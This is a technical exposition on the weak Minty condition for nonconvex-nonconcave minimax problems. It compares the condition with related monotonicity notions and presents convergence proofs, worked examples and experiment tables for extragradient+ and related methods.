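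Unlike the Minty condition, the weak version is compatible with attracting cycles. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues constructed the example

f(x, y) = xy + ψ(x) − ψ(y), with ψ(z) = z²/3 − z⁴/3 + 2z⁶/21,

where x and y lie between −4/3 and 4/3. The origin is a saddle point, with a repelling cycle around it and an attracting cycle farther out. The weak Minty condition holds on this square with ρ ≈ 0.12 and L ≈ 3.0, so ρL is about 0.36. The similar "forsaken" example of Hsieh and colleagues is much farther from the Minty condition. On the square from −3/2 to 3/2, L is about 12.4 and ρ must be at least 0.478, so ρL is at least 5.9.

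The condition is also restrictive because the allowance ρ‖F(z)‖² shrinks to zero near every stationary point, not only near z*. Suppose F has a second stationary point w at which its Jacobian J is invertible, and let z = w + tJ⁻¹(z* − w) for a small t > 0. Then F(z) is approximately t(z* − w), so players who follow −F(z) move straight away from z*. The product ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ is about −t‖w − z*‖², whereas the allowance is only about ρt²‖w − z*‖², so the inequality fails for small enough t, whatever the value of ρ. A function with two stationary points at which the Jacobian is invertible, such as f = −cos x with F = sin x, therefore has no weak Minty solution on the whole space.

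With constraints, Pethick, Latafat and colleagues replace F(z) in the inequality by F(z) + n, where n is zero inside the permitted set and, on the boundary, can be any vector that points out of the set at right angles to the boundary at z. Some simple constrained problems have no weak Minty solution either. Zhao and colleagues give an example, stated as a variational inequality, that corresponds to f = x²y with y ≤ 0. Every point with x = 0 or y = 0 is a Stampacchia solution. But at points near the origin with y < 0 and |x| much smaller than |y|, the ratio ⟨F(z), z⟩/‖F(z)‖² is about 1/(4y), which has no lower bound as y approaches 0. The origin is therefore not a weak Minty solution for any ρ, and similar calculations exclude the other Stampacchia solutions.

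### A linear test problem

The simplest problem that satisfies the weak Minty condition but not the Minty condition is

f(x, y) = −(a/2)x² + bxy + (a/2)y², with a > 0 and b ≥ 0.

Each player's own curvature now has the wrong sign, because f is dome-shaped for the player who minimises and bowl-shaped for the player who maximises. The operator is F(z) = (−ax + by, −bx − ay). The cross terms cancel both in its squared length and in its product with z:

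‖F(z)‖² = (a² + b²)‖z‖²,
⟨F(z), z⟩ = −a‖z‖².

Since F is linear, the first line gives L² = a² + b². Combining the two lines gives

⟨F(z), z⟩ = −(a/L²)‖F(z)‖²,

so the smallest possible value of ρ is a/L², and the weak Minty condition holds with equality at every point. Lee and Kim (2021), in *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, write the same function in terms of L and ρ. Setting a = ρL² and b = L√(1 − ρ²L²) produces a problem with any chosen L and any ρ up to 1/L.

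GDA diverges on this problem for every step size. One step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by

(1 + ηa)² + η²b² = 1 + 2ηa + η²L²,

which is above 1 for every η > 0. Smaller steps do not help, because even the continuous motion moves away from the origin like e^(at). The origin is also a bad outcome for both players, since each could gain by moving alone. The condition limits how F can point relative to z*, but not whether z* is worth finding.

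The ratio of rotation b to curvature a determines ρL, which equals a/√(a² + b²).

| b/a | ρL | Angle between −F(z) and the line to the solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 180° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 135° |
| 1.73 | 0.50 | 120° |
| 5 | 0.20 | 101° |
| 10 | 0.10 | 96° |

Rotation reduces ρL because it lengthens F without changing its component towards or away from the solution. With a fixed, ρ falls roughly like 1/b² once b is large. Strong interaction between the players therefore helps in a non-convex problem, even though it makes GDA fail on xy.

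Without interaction between the players, nothing offsets curvature of the wrong sign. Suppose a single player minimises h, and h has curvature −a < 0 in at least one direction at a stationary point z*, as at the maximum of −(a/2)x². Along that direction, the weak Minty condition near z* becomes −ax² ≥ −ρa²x², which requires ρ ≥ 1/a. Since a is at most L, ρ must be at least 1/L.

In minimisation over a single variable, the weak Minty condition with ρ below 1/L is equivalent to the Minty condition. If −F(x) pointed away from x* at some x, weak Minty would require |x − x*| ≤ ρ|F(x)| ≤ ρL|x − x*|, which is impossible when ρL < 1.

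The players' curvatures can also differ, as in f = −x² + 5xy − y², which has no Minty solution. A similar calculation gives L = 7 and ρ = 2/21, so ρL = 2/3. Here z* is a local minimax point, unlike the origin in the test problem.

### How the conditions are related

Three other conditions often appear alongside these, and all three compare F at arbitrary pairs of points.

- F is pseudomonotone if ⟨F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0 always implies ⟨F(z), z − w⟩ ≥ 0.
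- F is cohypomonotone, or negatively comonotone, if ⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z) − F(w)‖² for some ρ ≥ 0 and all z and w.
- F is hypomonotone if ⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ −μ‖z − w‖² for some μ ≥ 0 and all z and w.

Setting w = z*, where F(z*) = 0, turns pseudomonotonicity into the Minty condition and cohypomonotonicity into the weak Minty condition with the same ρ. Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues (2023), in *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size*, accordingly describe the weak Minty condition as a "star" variant of cohypomonotonicity, one that compares other points only with a solution. For problems that have a stationary point, the implications are

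monotone ⇒ pseudomonotone ⇒ Minty ⇒ weak Minty,
monotone ⇒ cohypomonotone ⇒ weak Minty.

Hypomonotonicity is a much weaker assumption than the other conditions. Alacaoglu, Kim and Wright (2024) note in *Revisiting Inexact Fixed-Point Iterations for Min-Max Problems* that, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every F with Lipschitz constant L is hypomonotone with μ = L. The other conditions therefore all imply it when F is Lipschitz.

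The table gives an example for each gap between the conditions. In the rows without y, the second player has no influence.

| f | Monotone | Pseudomonotone | Minty | Cohypomonotone | Weak Minty | Hypomonotone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| log(1 + x²) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| log(1 + x²) − log(1 + y²) | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
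| linear test problem | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| linear test problem + log(1 + u²) | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| −cos x | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| x² − ½cos(x²) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| −x²/2 − x⁴/4 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The derivative of log(1 + x²) is F(x) = 2x/(1 + x²), which decreases for x > 1, so F is not monotone. It is pseudomonotone, because it is a function of one variable whose sign changes only once, from negative to positive.

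F is not cohypomonotone for any ρ. For nearby points in one variable, cohypomonotonicity becomes F′ ≥ −ρ(F′)², so F′ can never lie strictly between −1/ρ and 0. But F′ changes continuously from positive to negative at x = 1, so it must take values in this range.

The operator in the third row is also the gradient of log(1 + x²) + log(1 + y²). Khanh and Lara use this sum, a loss function from robust statistics, to show that the Minty condition can hold without pseudomonotonicity. The product ⟨F(z), z⟩ is a sum of two non-negative terms, so the origin is a Minty solution. But with w = (1, 2) and z = (2, 1), ⟨F(w), z − w⟩ = 0.2 and ⟨F(z), z − w⟩ = −0.2, so F is not pseudomonotone.

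In the linear test problem, F(z) − F(w) = F(z − w), so cohypomonotonicity and the weak Minty condition are the same inequality. If we add log(1 + u²) to the objective, where u is another variable of the minimising player, the weak Minty condition still holds with the same ρ but cohypomonotonicity fails. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that some instances of von Neumann's ratio game, a simple two-player reinforcement learning problem, also satisfy the weak Minty condition but not cohypomonotonicity.

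The last two rows have operators that are not Lipschitz. For x² − ½cos(x²), F(x) = x(2 + sin x²) points away from 0, so players who follow −F(x) always approach 0. But the slope of F oscillates between larger and larger positive and negative values, so F is not hypomonotone. For −x²/2 − x⁴/4, F(x) = −x − x³ has slope −1 or less everywhere, so it satisfies the cohypomonotone inequality with ρ = 1. But no constant μ satisfies the hypomonotone inequality for all x.

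Cohypomonotonicity and hypomonotonicity are mirror images. Bauschke, Moursi and Wang (2019), in *Generalized monotone operators and their averaged resolvents*, prove that an operator is cohypomonotone exactly when its inverse, which takes F(z) back to z, is hypomonotone. Exchanging the roles of z and F(z) in one definition gives the other. The proof also gives a useful reformulation. F is cohypomonotone with constant ρ exactly when

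⟨F(z) − F(w), (z + ρF(z)) − (w + ρF(w))⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and w.

Attaching the vector F(z) to the shifted point z + ρF(z) instead of z gives a monotone operator. This is the same shift as in the geometric picture of the weak Minty condition, applied to every pair of points.

For differentiable F there is also a pointwise test. Letting w approach z shows that a cohypomonotone F must satisfy

vᵀJv ≥ −ρ‖Jv‖² for every vector v,

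where J is the Jacobian at any point z. If ρ is below 1/L, the converse holds too. The left side depends only on the players' own curvatures, because the antisymmetric interaction part of J cancels, but the interaction still makes the right side more negative and so easier to satisfy. In plain minimisation J is symmetric, and an eigenvalue λ must satisfy λ ≥ −ρλ². A negative eigenvalue would have to be −1/ρ or lower, which is impossible if ρ < 1/L. A minimisation problem that is cohypomonotone with ρ below 1/L is therefore convex.

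### Interaction dominance

Interaction dominance expresses the same idea through second derivatives of f. Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, introduced it to explain when the proximal point method converges. Suppose that f is γ-weakly convex in x and γ-weakly concave in y, which means that ∇²xx f and −∇²yy f have no eigenvalue below −γ. Let s be a proximal step size below 1/γ. Then f is (non-negatively) interaction dominant if the matrices

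∇²xx f + ∇²xy f (I/s − ∇²yy f)⁻¹ ∇²yx f,
−∇²yy f + ∇²yx f (I/s + ∇²xx f)⁻¹ ∇²xy f

have no negative eigenvalues at any point.

In the upper matrix, the second term is the curvature that the first player gains from the second player's reply. Let the second player move from y to v at a cost of ‖v − y‖²/(2s). The value for the first player is then

max over v of f(x, v) − ‖v − y‖²/(2s),

and the upper matrix is the second derivative of this function in x. Interaction dominance means that this function is convex in x for every y, and that the corresponding function for the second player is concave in y. A player who seems to gain by leaving a point, with the opponent held fixed, then finds that the opponent's reply removes the gain. The local minimax point of −x² + 5xy − y² is stable against deviations by the first player for the same reason.

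For the linear test problem, both matrices are the number −a + b²/(1/s − a). It is non-negative exactly when s ≥ a/(a² + b²), which is the value of ρ for this problem. The match is not a coincidence. Hajizadeh, Lu and Grimmer (2022), in *On the Linear Convergence of Extra-Gradient Methods for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, show that three statements are equivalent for twice-differentiable f and s below 1/γ:

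- f is interaction dominant with step size s;
- F is cohypomonotone with constant ρ = s;
- the saddle envelope of f is convex-concave.

The saddle envelope is a smoothed version of f in which both players can move at a cost,

fₛ(x, y) = min over u, max over v, of f(u, v) + ‖u − x‖²/(2s) − ‖v − y‖²/(2s).

Grimmer and colleagues proved that it has the same stationary points as f. Its operator at a point z is F(z⁺), where z⁺ is the result of a proximal step from z, so that z = z⁺ + sF(z⁺). For two starting points z and w,

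⟨F(z⁺) − F(w⁺), z − w⟩ = ⟨F(z⁺) − F(w⁺), z⁺ − w⁺⟩ + s‖F(z⁺) − F(w⁺)‖².

The left side is non-negative for all pairs when the envelope is convex-concave, and the right side is non-negative for all pairs when F is cohypomonotone with constant s. Every point is the result of a proximal step from some point, so the two conditions are equivalent.

Without interaction, the second term in each matrix is zero, and interaction dominance reduces to ordinary convexity and concavity. Lee and Kim mention −(γ/2)x² + (γ/2)y² as the extreme case, which is the test problem with b = 0. No step size s below 1/γ works for it.

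Grimmer and colleagues show how the strength of the interaction changes the behaviour of the proximal point method. Their example has a bilinear term Axy, and each player's own function is non-convex with two dips. For small A, runs converge to one of four stationary points, depending on where they start. For intermediate A, all runs end up on a cycle. For large A, all runs converge to a single stationary point. Their theorems show that, more generally, the method converges globally under strong interaction, converges locally under weak interaction, and may cycle or diverge in between.

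The case of small A fits the earlier result that two stationary points with invertible Jacobians rule out a weak Minty solution. But if each player's own function is a fourth-degree polynomial with two dips, no value of A gives interaction dominance on the whole plane. Far from the centre, the second player's own function curves so strongly that y hardly responds to x, and this response adds too little curvature to offset the hump between the first player's dips.

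### Conventions for ρ

Authors define ρ with different signs and factors, so limits on ρ from different papers are not directly comparable. The last column of the table converts each limit to the form ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖² with ρ ≥ 0, or to the matching form for pairs of points.

| Source | Right side of the inequality | Limit in the paper | Limit after conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
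| Diakonikolas and colleagues | −(ρ/2)‖F(z)‖² | ρ < 1/(4L) | ρ < 1/(8L) |
| Zhao and colleagues | −(ρ/2)‖F(z)‖² | none | halve any value of ρ |
| Lee and Kim | ρ‖F(z) − F(w)‖² | ρ > −1/(2L) | ρ < 1/(2L) |
| Pethick and colleagues (both papers) | ρ‖F(z)‖² | ρ > −1/(2L) | ρ < 1/(2L) |
| Bauschke and colleagues | ρ‖F(z) − F(w)‖² | ρ > −1, for proximal step 1 | ρ < η, for proximal step η |
| Hajizadeh and colleagues | −s‖F(z) − F(w)‖² | s < 1/γ | ρ = s < 1/γ |
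| Alacaoglu and colleagues | −ρ‖F(z)‖² | ρ < 1/L | ρ < 1/L |

The limits also differ in what they guarantee. Most bound the range in which some algorithm has been proved to converge, but Bauschke and colleagues' limit ensures that a proximal step has at most one result, and Hajizadeh and colleagues' limit ensures that the saddle envelope is well defined.

Arefizadeh and Nedić use "weak Minty solution" for a different condition, ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ η‖z − z*‖² with a negative η, so the allowance depends on the distance to z* rather than on the length of F(z). Without constraints, every stationary point of an operator with Lipschitz constant L satisfies this with η = −L. All the stationary points of −cos x therefore qualify, although none is a weak Minty solution in the sense of Diakonikolas and colleagues.

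## Extragradient with a long trial step and a short update

In plain extragradient, the trial step and the update have the same length. Diakonikolas and colleagues proposed the weak Minty condition together with a method that gives them different lengths, extragradient+ or EG+:

z̄ = z − γF(z),  z⁺ = z − αγF(z̄).

The number α lies between 0 and 1, and α = 1 gives back plain extragradient. If F has Lipschitz constant L and the weak Minty condition holds with constant ρ, EG+ converges whenever

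γ ≤ 1/L  and  0 < α < 1 − 2ρ/γ.

Such an α exists only if γ is longer than 2ρ, so the trial step can be too short as well as too long.

### The proof

The points z and z̄ are γ‖F(z)‖ apart. Since γL is at most 1, Lipschitz continuity gives ‖F(z̄) − F(z)‖ ≤ γL‖F(z)‖ ≤ ‖F(z)‖. Squaring both ends and cancelling ‖F(z)‖² leaves

2⟨F(z̄), F(z)⟩ ≥ ‖F(z̄)‖².

The weak Minty condition at the trial point is

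⟨F(z̄), z̄ − z*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z̄)‖².

Because z = z̄ + γF(z), we can combine the two:

⟨F(z̄), z − z*⟩ = ⟨F(z̄), z̄ − z*⟩ + γ⟨F(z̄), F(z)⟩ ≥ (γ/2 − ρ)‖F(z̄)‖².

Now expand the squared distance after the update and insert this bound:

‖z⁺ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2αγ⟨F(z̄), z − z*⟩ + α²γ²‖F(z̄)‖²
≤ ‖z − z*‖² − αγ²(1 − 2ρ/γ − α)‖F(z̄)‖².

If α is below 1 − 2ρ/γ, the distance to z* falls at every step until F(z̄) = 0. The total decrease of the squared distance cannot exceed D², where D is the distance from the starting point to z*. After T steps, at least one trial point therefore satisfies

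‖F(z̄)‖² ≤ D²/(αγ²(1 − 2ρ/γ − α)T).

So ‖F‖ at the best trial point falls like 1/√T. The bound is smallest when α is half its limit, and with γ = 1/L it then becomes

‖F(z̄)‖ ≤ 2LD/((1 − 2ρL)√T).

For ρ = 0 this equals the bound for extragradient on monotone problems. For ρL = 0.3 it is 2.5 times as large, so EG+ may need about six times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. If γ is below 1/L, a similar bound holds for the iterates, because ‖F(z̄)‖ is then at least (1 − γL)‖F(z)‖.

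The proof uses the weak Minty inequality only at the trial points, and Diakonikolas and colleagues note that these stay within 2D of z*. The proof therefore still works if the condition fails outside this ball. For example, f = −cos x has no weak Minty solution on the whole line, but its minimum at 0 satisfies the Minty condition for x between −π and π, so the proof covers every starting point within π/2 of 0.

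The proof also never uses F(z*) = 0. If some point z*, stationary or not, satisfies the inequality everywhere with ρ below 1/(2L), then the trial points of EG+ stay bounded while ‖F(z̄)‖ goes to zero, so they accumulate at a stationary point. The inequality alone therefore guarantees that a stationary point exists.

### Why the trial step has to be long

The two inequalities in the proof compare positions along the direction −F(z̄). By Lipschitz continuity, the trial point is ahead of z by at least (γ/2)‖F(z̄)‖. The weak Minty condition allows the solution to lie behind the trial point by at most ρ‖F(z̄)‖. If γ > 2ρ, the solution is therefore ahead of z by at least (γ/2 − ρ)‖F(z̄)‖, and a short update from z along −F(z̄) brings the players closer to it. With a shorter trial step, the solution could be behind z, and the update would move away from it.

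This picture also explains the limit on α. Moving straight towards a plane brings us closer to every point on the far side, as long as we travel less than twice the distance to the plane. Here the plane is at least (γ/2 − ρ)‖F(z̄)‖ away and the update has length αγ‖F(z̄)‖, so αγ must be less than γ − 2ρ.

Böhm (2023) points out in *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* that, under the weak Minty condition, a method can fail to converge because its step is too small. In minimisation, by contrast, a smaller step is slower but safer.

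The requirement γ > 2ρ is slightly stricter than necessary when γ is below 1/L. A lemma in *Polyak-Type Extragradient Methods for Monotone Root-Finding Problems* (Yoon, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) implies that ⟨F(z̄), F(z)⟩ is at least ‖F(z̄)‖²/(1 + γL), and its proof does not need monotonicity. With 1/(1 + γL) in place of the factor ½, the argument above works whenever γ/(1 + γL) exceeds ρ. At γ = 1/L both conditions become ρ < 1/(2L).

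### From 1/(8L) to 1/(2L)

The original theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses γ = 1/L and α = 1/2 and requires ρ < 1/(8L). In the notation used here, it guarantees a trial point with

‖F(z̄)‖² ≤ 8L²D²/((1 − 8ρL)T).

With the same step sizes, the proof above gives 4L²D²/((1 − 4ρL)T) and works for ρ up to 1/(4L). The original proof loses the factor of two where it replaces an inner product with a sum of two squares. For problems with a true Minty solution, Diakonikolas and colleagues also extended EG+ to ℓp norms, which measure distance by adding p-th powers of the coordinates. To reach ‖F‖ ≤ ε, this method takes on the order of 1/ε² steps for p between 1 and 2, and 1/ε^p steps for larger p.

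Pethick and colleagues proved convergence for every ρ below 1/(2L), with the same range for α as above. At ρ = 1/(8L), for example, α can be anything below 3/4. They also included constraints, which Diakonikolas and colleagues had left open. For a closed convex set of permitted points, their method is

z̄ = P(z − γF(z)),
v = F(z̄) − F(z) + (z − z̄)/γ,
z⁺ = z − αγv,

where P maps a point to the nearest permitted one. Without constraints, (z − z̄)/γ equals F(z), so v is just F(z̄). With constraints, v is F(z̄) plus a vector that points out of the permitted set at right angles to its boundary at z̄, or zero if z̄ is inside. The constrained version of the weak Minty condition allows exactly such vectors.

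The proof is almost the same. From the definition of v,

z − z̄ − γv = γ(F(z) − F(z̄)),

and the right side is no longer than z − z̄ when γ ≤ 1/L. Squaring gives 2⟨v, z − z̄⟩ ≥ γ‖v‖², which takes the place of the first inequality. The rest of the argument then holds with v instead of F(z̄), and if v is zero, z̄ is a solution in the Stampacchia sense. The method projects only once per step. The trial points are always permitted, but the iterates z may leave the set, so F has to make sense outside it. For ρ = 0 and α = 1, this is a method that Paul Tseng published in 2000.

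### Choosing α by projection

A fixed α has to be small enough for the worst case. Pethick and colleagues also let the method compute a new update length at every step, at no extra gradient cost. At the trial point, the weak Minty condition restricts the solution to the half-space of points w with

⟨F(z̄), z̄ − w⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z̄)‖².

The update projects z onto this half-space, that is, it moves z to the nearest point in it. The result is z⁺ = z − sF(z̄) with

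s = ⟨F(z̄), z − z̄⟩/‖F(z̄)‖² − ρ.

By the Lipschitz inequality, s is at least γ/2 − ρ, so it is positive when γ > 2ρ. Projecting onto a half-space that contains z* lowers the squared distance to z* by at least s²‖F(z̄)‖². The worst-case guarantee is therefore the same as for the best fixed α, but the step is longer wherever F varies less than L allows. The rule needs a value for ρ, though any overestimate below γ/2 works. One can also multiply the step by any fixed factor between 0 and 2.

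The projection idea dates from the 1990s, when Mikhail Solodov developed it with Paul Tseng and with Benar Svaiter for problems with ρ = 0. Yoon and colleagues instead derive the same step for monotone F by choosing the update length that minimises the upper bound on ‖z⁺ − z*‖². Boris Polyak's step size for gradient descent also comes from minimising this kind of bound, but it requires the minimum value of the function, which is often unknown. The extragradient step requires only vectors that the method has already computed.

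### A linear problem that matches the limit

The linear test problem from the previous section shows that the limit on α is exact. Take L = 1 and ρ = 0.3, which gives approximately

f(x, y) = −0.15x² + 0.954xy + 0.15y².

GDA diverges on this function for every step size, and so does plain extragradient. EG+ with γ = 1/L multiplies the squared distance to the origin at every step by

1 − 2(1 + ρL)α(1 − 2ρL − α) = 1 − 2.6α(0.4 − α).

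| α | Factor for the squared distance per step | Distance after 100 steps, from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plain extragradient) | 2.56 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 451 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.922 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 0.896 | 0.004 |

The border lies at α = 0.4, which is exactly the predicted value 1 − 2ρL. Both inequalities in the proof are equalities here, because F stretches every distance by a factor of exactly L and the weak Minty condition holds with equality at every point. The projection rule gives α = 0.2 at each step, which is the best fixed value.

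Pethick and colleagues used this family of problems to prove a lower bound. For γ = 1/L and any fixed α between 0 and 1, if ρL is at least (1 − α)/2, there is a problem on which EG+ does not converge. With this γ, convergence therefore cannot be guaranteed for α = 1/2 once ρ reaches 1/(4L), or for any fixed α once ρ reaches 1/(2L). The bound applies only to EG+ with this trial step, and other methods tolerate larger ρ, as the next section explains.

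On the test problem, EG+ diverges for every α if we shorten the trial step to γ = 0.3. It converges for small enough α once γ exceeds about 0.37, while the proof requires 0.6, or 0.43 in the refined version.

### Escaping an attracting cycle

Extragradient with shrinking steps can end up on the attracting cycle of f = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4). This function satisfies the weak Minty condition, as a short calculation shows. Its operator is F(z) = (y, −x − ε(y − y³)). The xy terms cancel in the product with z, which leaves

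⟨F(z), z⟩ = −ε(y² − y⁴) ≥ −εy² ≥ −ε‖F(z)‖².

The last step holds because y is one of the two components of F(z), so the condition holds on the whole plane with ρ = ε. No smaller ρ works, since ⟨F(z), z⟩/‖F(z)‖² tends to −ε as z approaches the origin along the line x = −εy.

The function has no finite Lipschitz constant L on the whole plane because of the term y³, but the proof needs L only within distance 2D of the solution. Let ε = 0.1 and take starting points within distance D = 1.3 of the origin, an area that contains the whole attracting cycle. In the ball of radius 2.6, L is about 2.35, so a trial step of γ = 0.4 is short enough, and it is also longer than 2ε = 0.2. The proof then guarantees that EG+ with any α below 0.5 leaves the cycle and converges to the origin.

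This does not contradict the trapping theorems of Hsieh and colleagues, in which the trial step shrinks to zero and the difference F(z̄) − F(z) between extragradient and GDA vanishes with it. If γ stays fixed and only the update shrinks, the difference remains, and the method follows a different differential equation:

dz/dt = −F(z − γF(z)).

Along this motion, half the squared distance to z* changes at the rate −⟨F(z̄), z − z*⟩. The proof bounds this rate above by −(γ/2 − ρ)‖F(z̄)‖². If γ is greater than 2ρ, the distance shrinks wherever F(z̄) is not zero, so the equation has no cycles. If both steps shrink toward zero, γ eventually drops below 2ρ and the bound no longer rules out cycles.

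This also explains why extragradient stayed near the cycle in the constant-step runs of Hsieh and colleagues with ε = 0.1. Their step was 0.01, which is a twentieth of 2ε and a tenth of ε, the threshold that the averaging argument gave for plain extragradient.

In this example, EG+ escapes the cycle but reaches the origin, which is a bad outcome for the second player. The stationary point that EG+ finds need not be a good outcome for the players.

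### Using the local curvature

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole problem is often pessimistic. The PolarGame of Pethick and colleagues is an extreme case. With r² = x² + y², its operator is

F(z) = a(r² − 1)(r² − 9/16)·z + (−y, x),

on the square where x and y lie between −1.1 and 1.1. It describes a two-player game that is not zero-sum. Under the continuous motion dz/dt = −F(z), the circle r = 1 attracts nearby points, the circle r = 3/4 repels them, and the origin is stable. The number a controls how far the game is from satisfying the Minty condition. Pethick and colleagues computed ρ and L exactly for three values, which give ρL ≈ 0.89 for a = 1, just under 0.5 for a = 3/4, and 0.10 for a = 1/3.

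For a = 1, L is about 18.5, so a trial step of 1/L is only 0.054, which is below the required 2ρ = 0.095. But F changes this fast only in the corners of the square. On the attracting circle, the norm of the Jacobian of F (its largest stretching factor) is about 1.5, which allows a trial step of up to about 0.65.

The proof of EG+ uses Lipschitz continuity only between z and z̄, so the trial step can adapt to the local Lipschitz constant, as it does in CurvatureEG+ by Pethick and colleagues.

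1. Set γ slightly below 1/‖J(z)‖, where J(z) is the Jacobian of F at the current point.
2. Compute the trial point z̄. If γ‖F(z̄) − F(z)‖ is larger than ν‖z̄ − z‖, for a fixed ν just below 1, shorten γ by a constant factor and try again.
3. Update with the projection rule.

A few products of J with vectors are enough to compute ‖J(z)‖, without writing out the full Jacobian. The method converges if every accepted trial step exceeds 2ρ by some fixed margin. Once the iterates are close to a solution, the method always accepts its first choice of γ.

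Pethick and colleagues compared four methods without gradient noise. Their GlobalForsaken example is the function xy + ψ(x) − ψ(y) from the previous section. They ran the linear test problem with limits on x and y to keep the iterates bounded. All the methods except CurvatureEG+ used γ = 1/L.

| Problem | ρL | α = 1 | α = 1/2 | Projection rule | CurvatureEG+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
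| GlobalForsaken | 0.36 | converged | converged | converged | converged |
| Linear test problem | 0.33 | failed | failed | converged | converged |
| Forsaken example of Hsieh and colleagues | at least 5.9 | cycled | cycled | cycled | converged |

On GlobalForsaken, the proof covers a fixed α only below 0.28, but the method also converged with α = 1/2 and α = 1. The limit on α is exact only for the worst problem with a given ρL. The linear test problem is that worst problem, and only values below 1/3 work on it. CurvatureEG+ also converged on a PolarGame with ρ above 1/(2L), and in some runs on PolarGames even plain extragradient with a constant step escaped the cycles.

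CurvatureEG+ succeeds on the forsaken example even though its theorem doesn't cover that case. The example has ρ of at least 0.478, so the theorem requires trial steps longer than about 0.96. But ‖J‖ is about 1.42 near the solution, so the method's trial steps there are shorter than 0.71. The solution is stable under the continuous motion, so the method mainly has to get past the repelling cycle, and its trial steps were long enough for that.

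Böhm's adaptive version of EG+ avoids both the Jacobian and the repeated attempts. It estimates the local Lipschitz constant from the last two points at which it computed F,

γₖ = min(γₖ₋₁, τ‖zₖ₋₁ − z̄ₖ₋₁‖/‖F(zₖ₋₁) − F(z̄ₖ₋₁)‖),

with τ between 0 and 1, and uses α = 1/2. It converges if the value at which γ settles is above 4ρ, but the rate applies only after an unknown number of initial steps. Since γ can never grow again, one visit to a region of high curvature shortens every later step. On the forsaken example, this method also reached the solution, and it did so faster than CurvatureEG+, while the methods with fixed steps of at most 1/L failed.

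Choudhury and Loizou (2025), in *Extragradient Method for $(L_0, L_1)$-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems*, treat operators with no global Lipschitz constant at all. They assume instead that ‖J(z)‖ is at most L₀ + L₁‖F(z)‖ for two constants L₀ and L₁, so F may change faster where it is large. For example, x³/3 + xy − y³/3 has no finite L, and in their runs ‖J‖ grew together with ‖F‖. Their version of EG+ uses α = 1/2 and the trial step

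γ = 0.56/(L₀ + L₁‖F(z)‖).

Their guarantee for weak Minty problems is only local. The proof above suggests why, since it requires γ > 4ρ when α = 1/2, and this γ falls to 4ρ or below where ‖F‖ is large.

### One gradient per step

EG+ computes two gradients per step. Böhm applied the same change of step lengths to the optimistic gradient method, which reuses the gradient from the previous trial point:

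z̄ₖ = zₖ − γF(z̄ₖ₋₁),  zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − αγF(z̄ₖ).

Eliminating zₖ gives a single formula for the trial points, which is the form Böhm uses for this method, OGDA+:

z̄ₖ₊₁ = z̄ₖ − γ((1 + α)F(z̄ₖ) − F(z̄ₖ₋₁)).

For α = 1 this is the usual optimistic method. Böhm proved convergence under the weak Minty condition if

2ρ < γ ≤ (1 − α)/((1 + α)L).

The best of T trial points then satisfies ‖F(z̄)‖² ≤ D²/(αγ(γ − 2ρ)T), where D is now the distance from z₀ to z*. As α approaches zero, γ can approach 1/L, so the method tolerates every ρ below 1/(2L), as EG+ does. But for any given α, the upper limit on γ is lower than for EG+.

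OGDA+ needs shorter steps than EG+, which largely cancels its saving in gradients. For ρL = 0.3, its α has to be below 0.25. With the best choices of γ and α, the guaranteed bound on ‖F‖² after G gradients is about 56L²D²/G, compared with 50L²D²/G for EG+. Actual runs can favour either method. On the linear test problem with the same ρL, EG+ with α = 0.2 halves the distance to the solution about every 25 gradients, and OGDA+ with γ = 0.8/L and α = 0.1 does so about every 19. In Böhm's PolarGame experiments, OGDA+ needed a reduced α even though ρL was only about 0.10. Böhm concluded that OGDA+ has little advantage over EG+ on most problems.

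The exception was the linear test problem with ρ exactly 1/(2L). EG+ with γ = 1/L fails on this problem for every α. OGDA+ converged quickly, even though its theorem requires 2ρ < γ < 1/L and no such γ exists here.

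## How much non-convexity can be tolerated, and at what speed

EG+ with a trial step of 1/L can fail once ρ reaches 1/(2L), because the trial point may be only (γ/2)‖F(z̄)‖ ahead of z. A proximal step uses the gradient at its own end point, so it ends the full η‖F‖ ahead of z. Methods that approximate a proximal step, then move only part of the way to the resulting point, therefore converge for every ρ below 1/L, which is twice the range.

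### Part of a proximal step

Let J(z) be the result of a proximal step from z, so that z = J(z) + ηF(J(z)). Mathematicians call the map J the resolvent. Write p = J(z) and g = F(p). The weak Minty condition at p is ⟨g, p − z*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖g‖², and the proximal identity becomes

‖p − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨g, p − z*⟩ − η²‖g‖²
≤ ‖z − z*‖² − η(η − 2ρ)‖g‖².

A full proximal step therefore brings the players closer to z* whenever η is above 2ρ.

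A relaxed step goes only a fraction θ of the way, z⁺ = z + θ(p − z) = z − θηg. Since z = p + ηg,

⟨g, z − z*⟩ = ⟨g, p − z*⟩ + η‖g‖² ≥ (η − ρ)‖g‖²,

and expanding the square gives

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − θη²(2(1 − ρ/η) − θ)‖g‖².

Now it is enough that η > ρ and 0 < θ < 2(1 − ρ/η). For η between ρ and 2ρ, the solution is still ahead of z, but it may be so close that a full step ends farther from it than z was.

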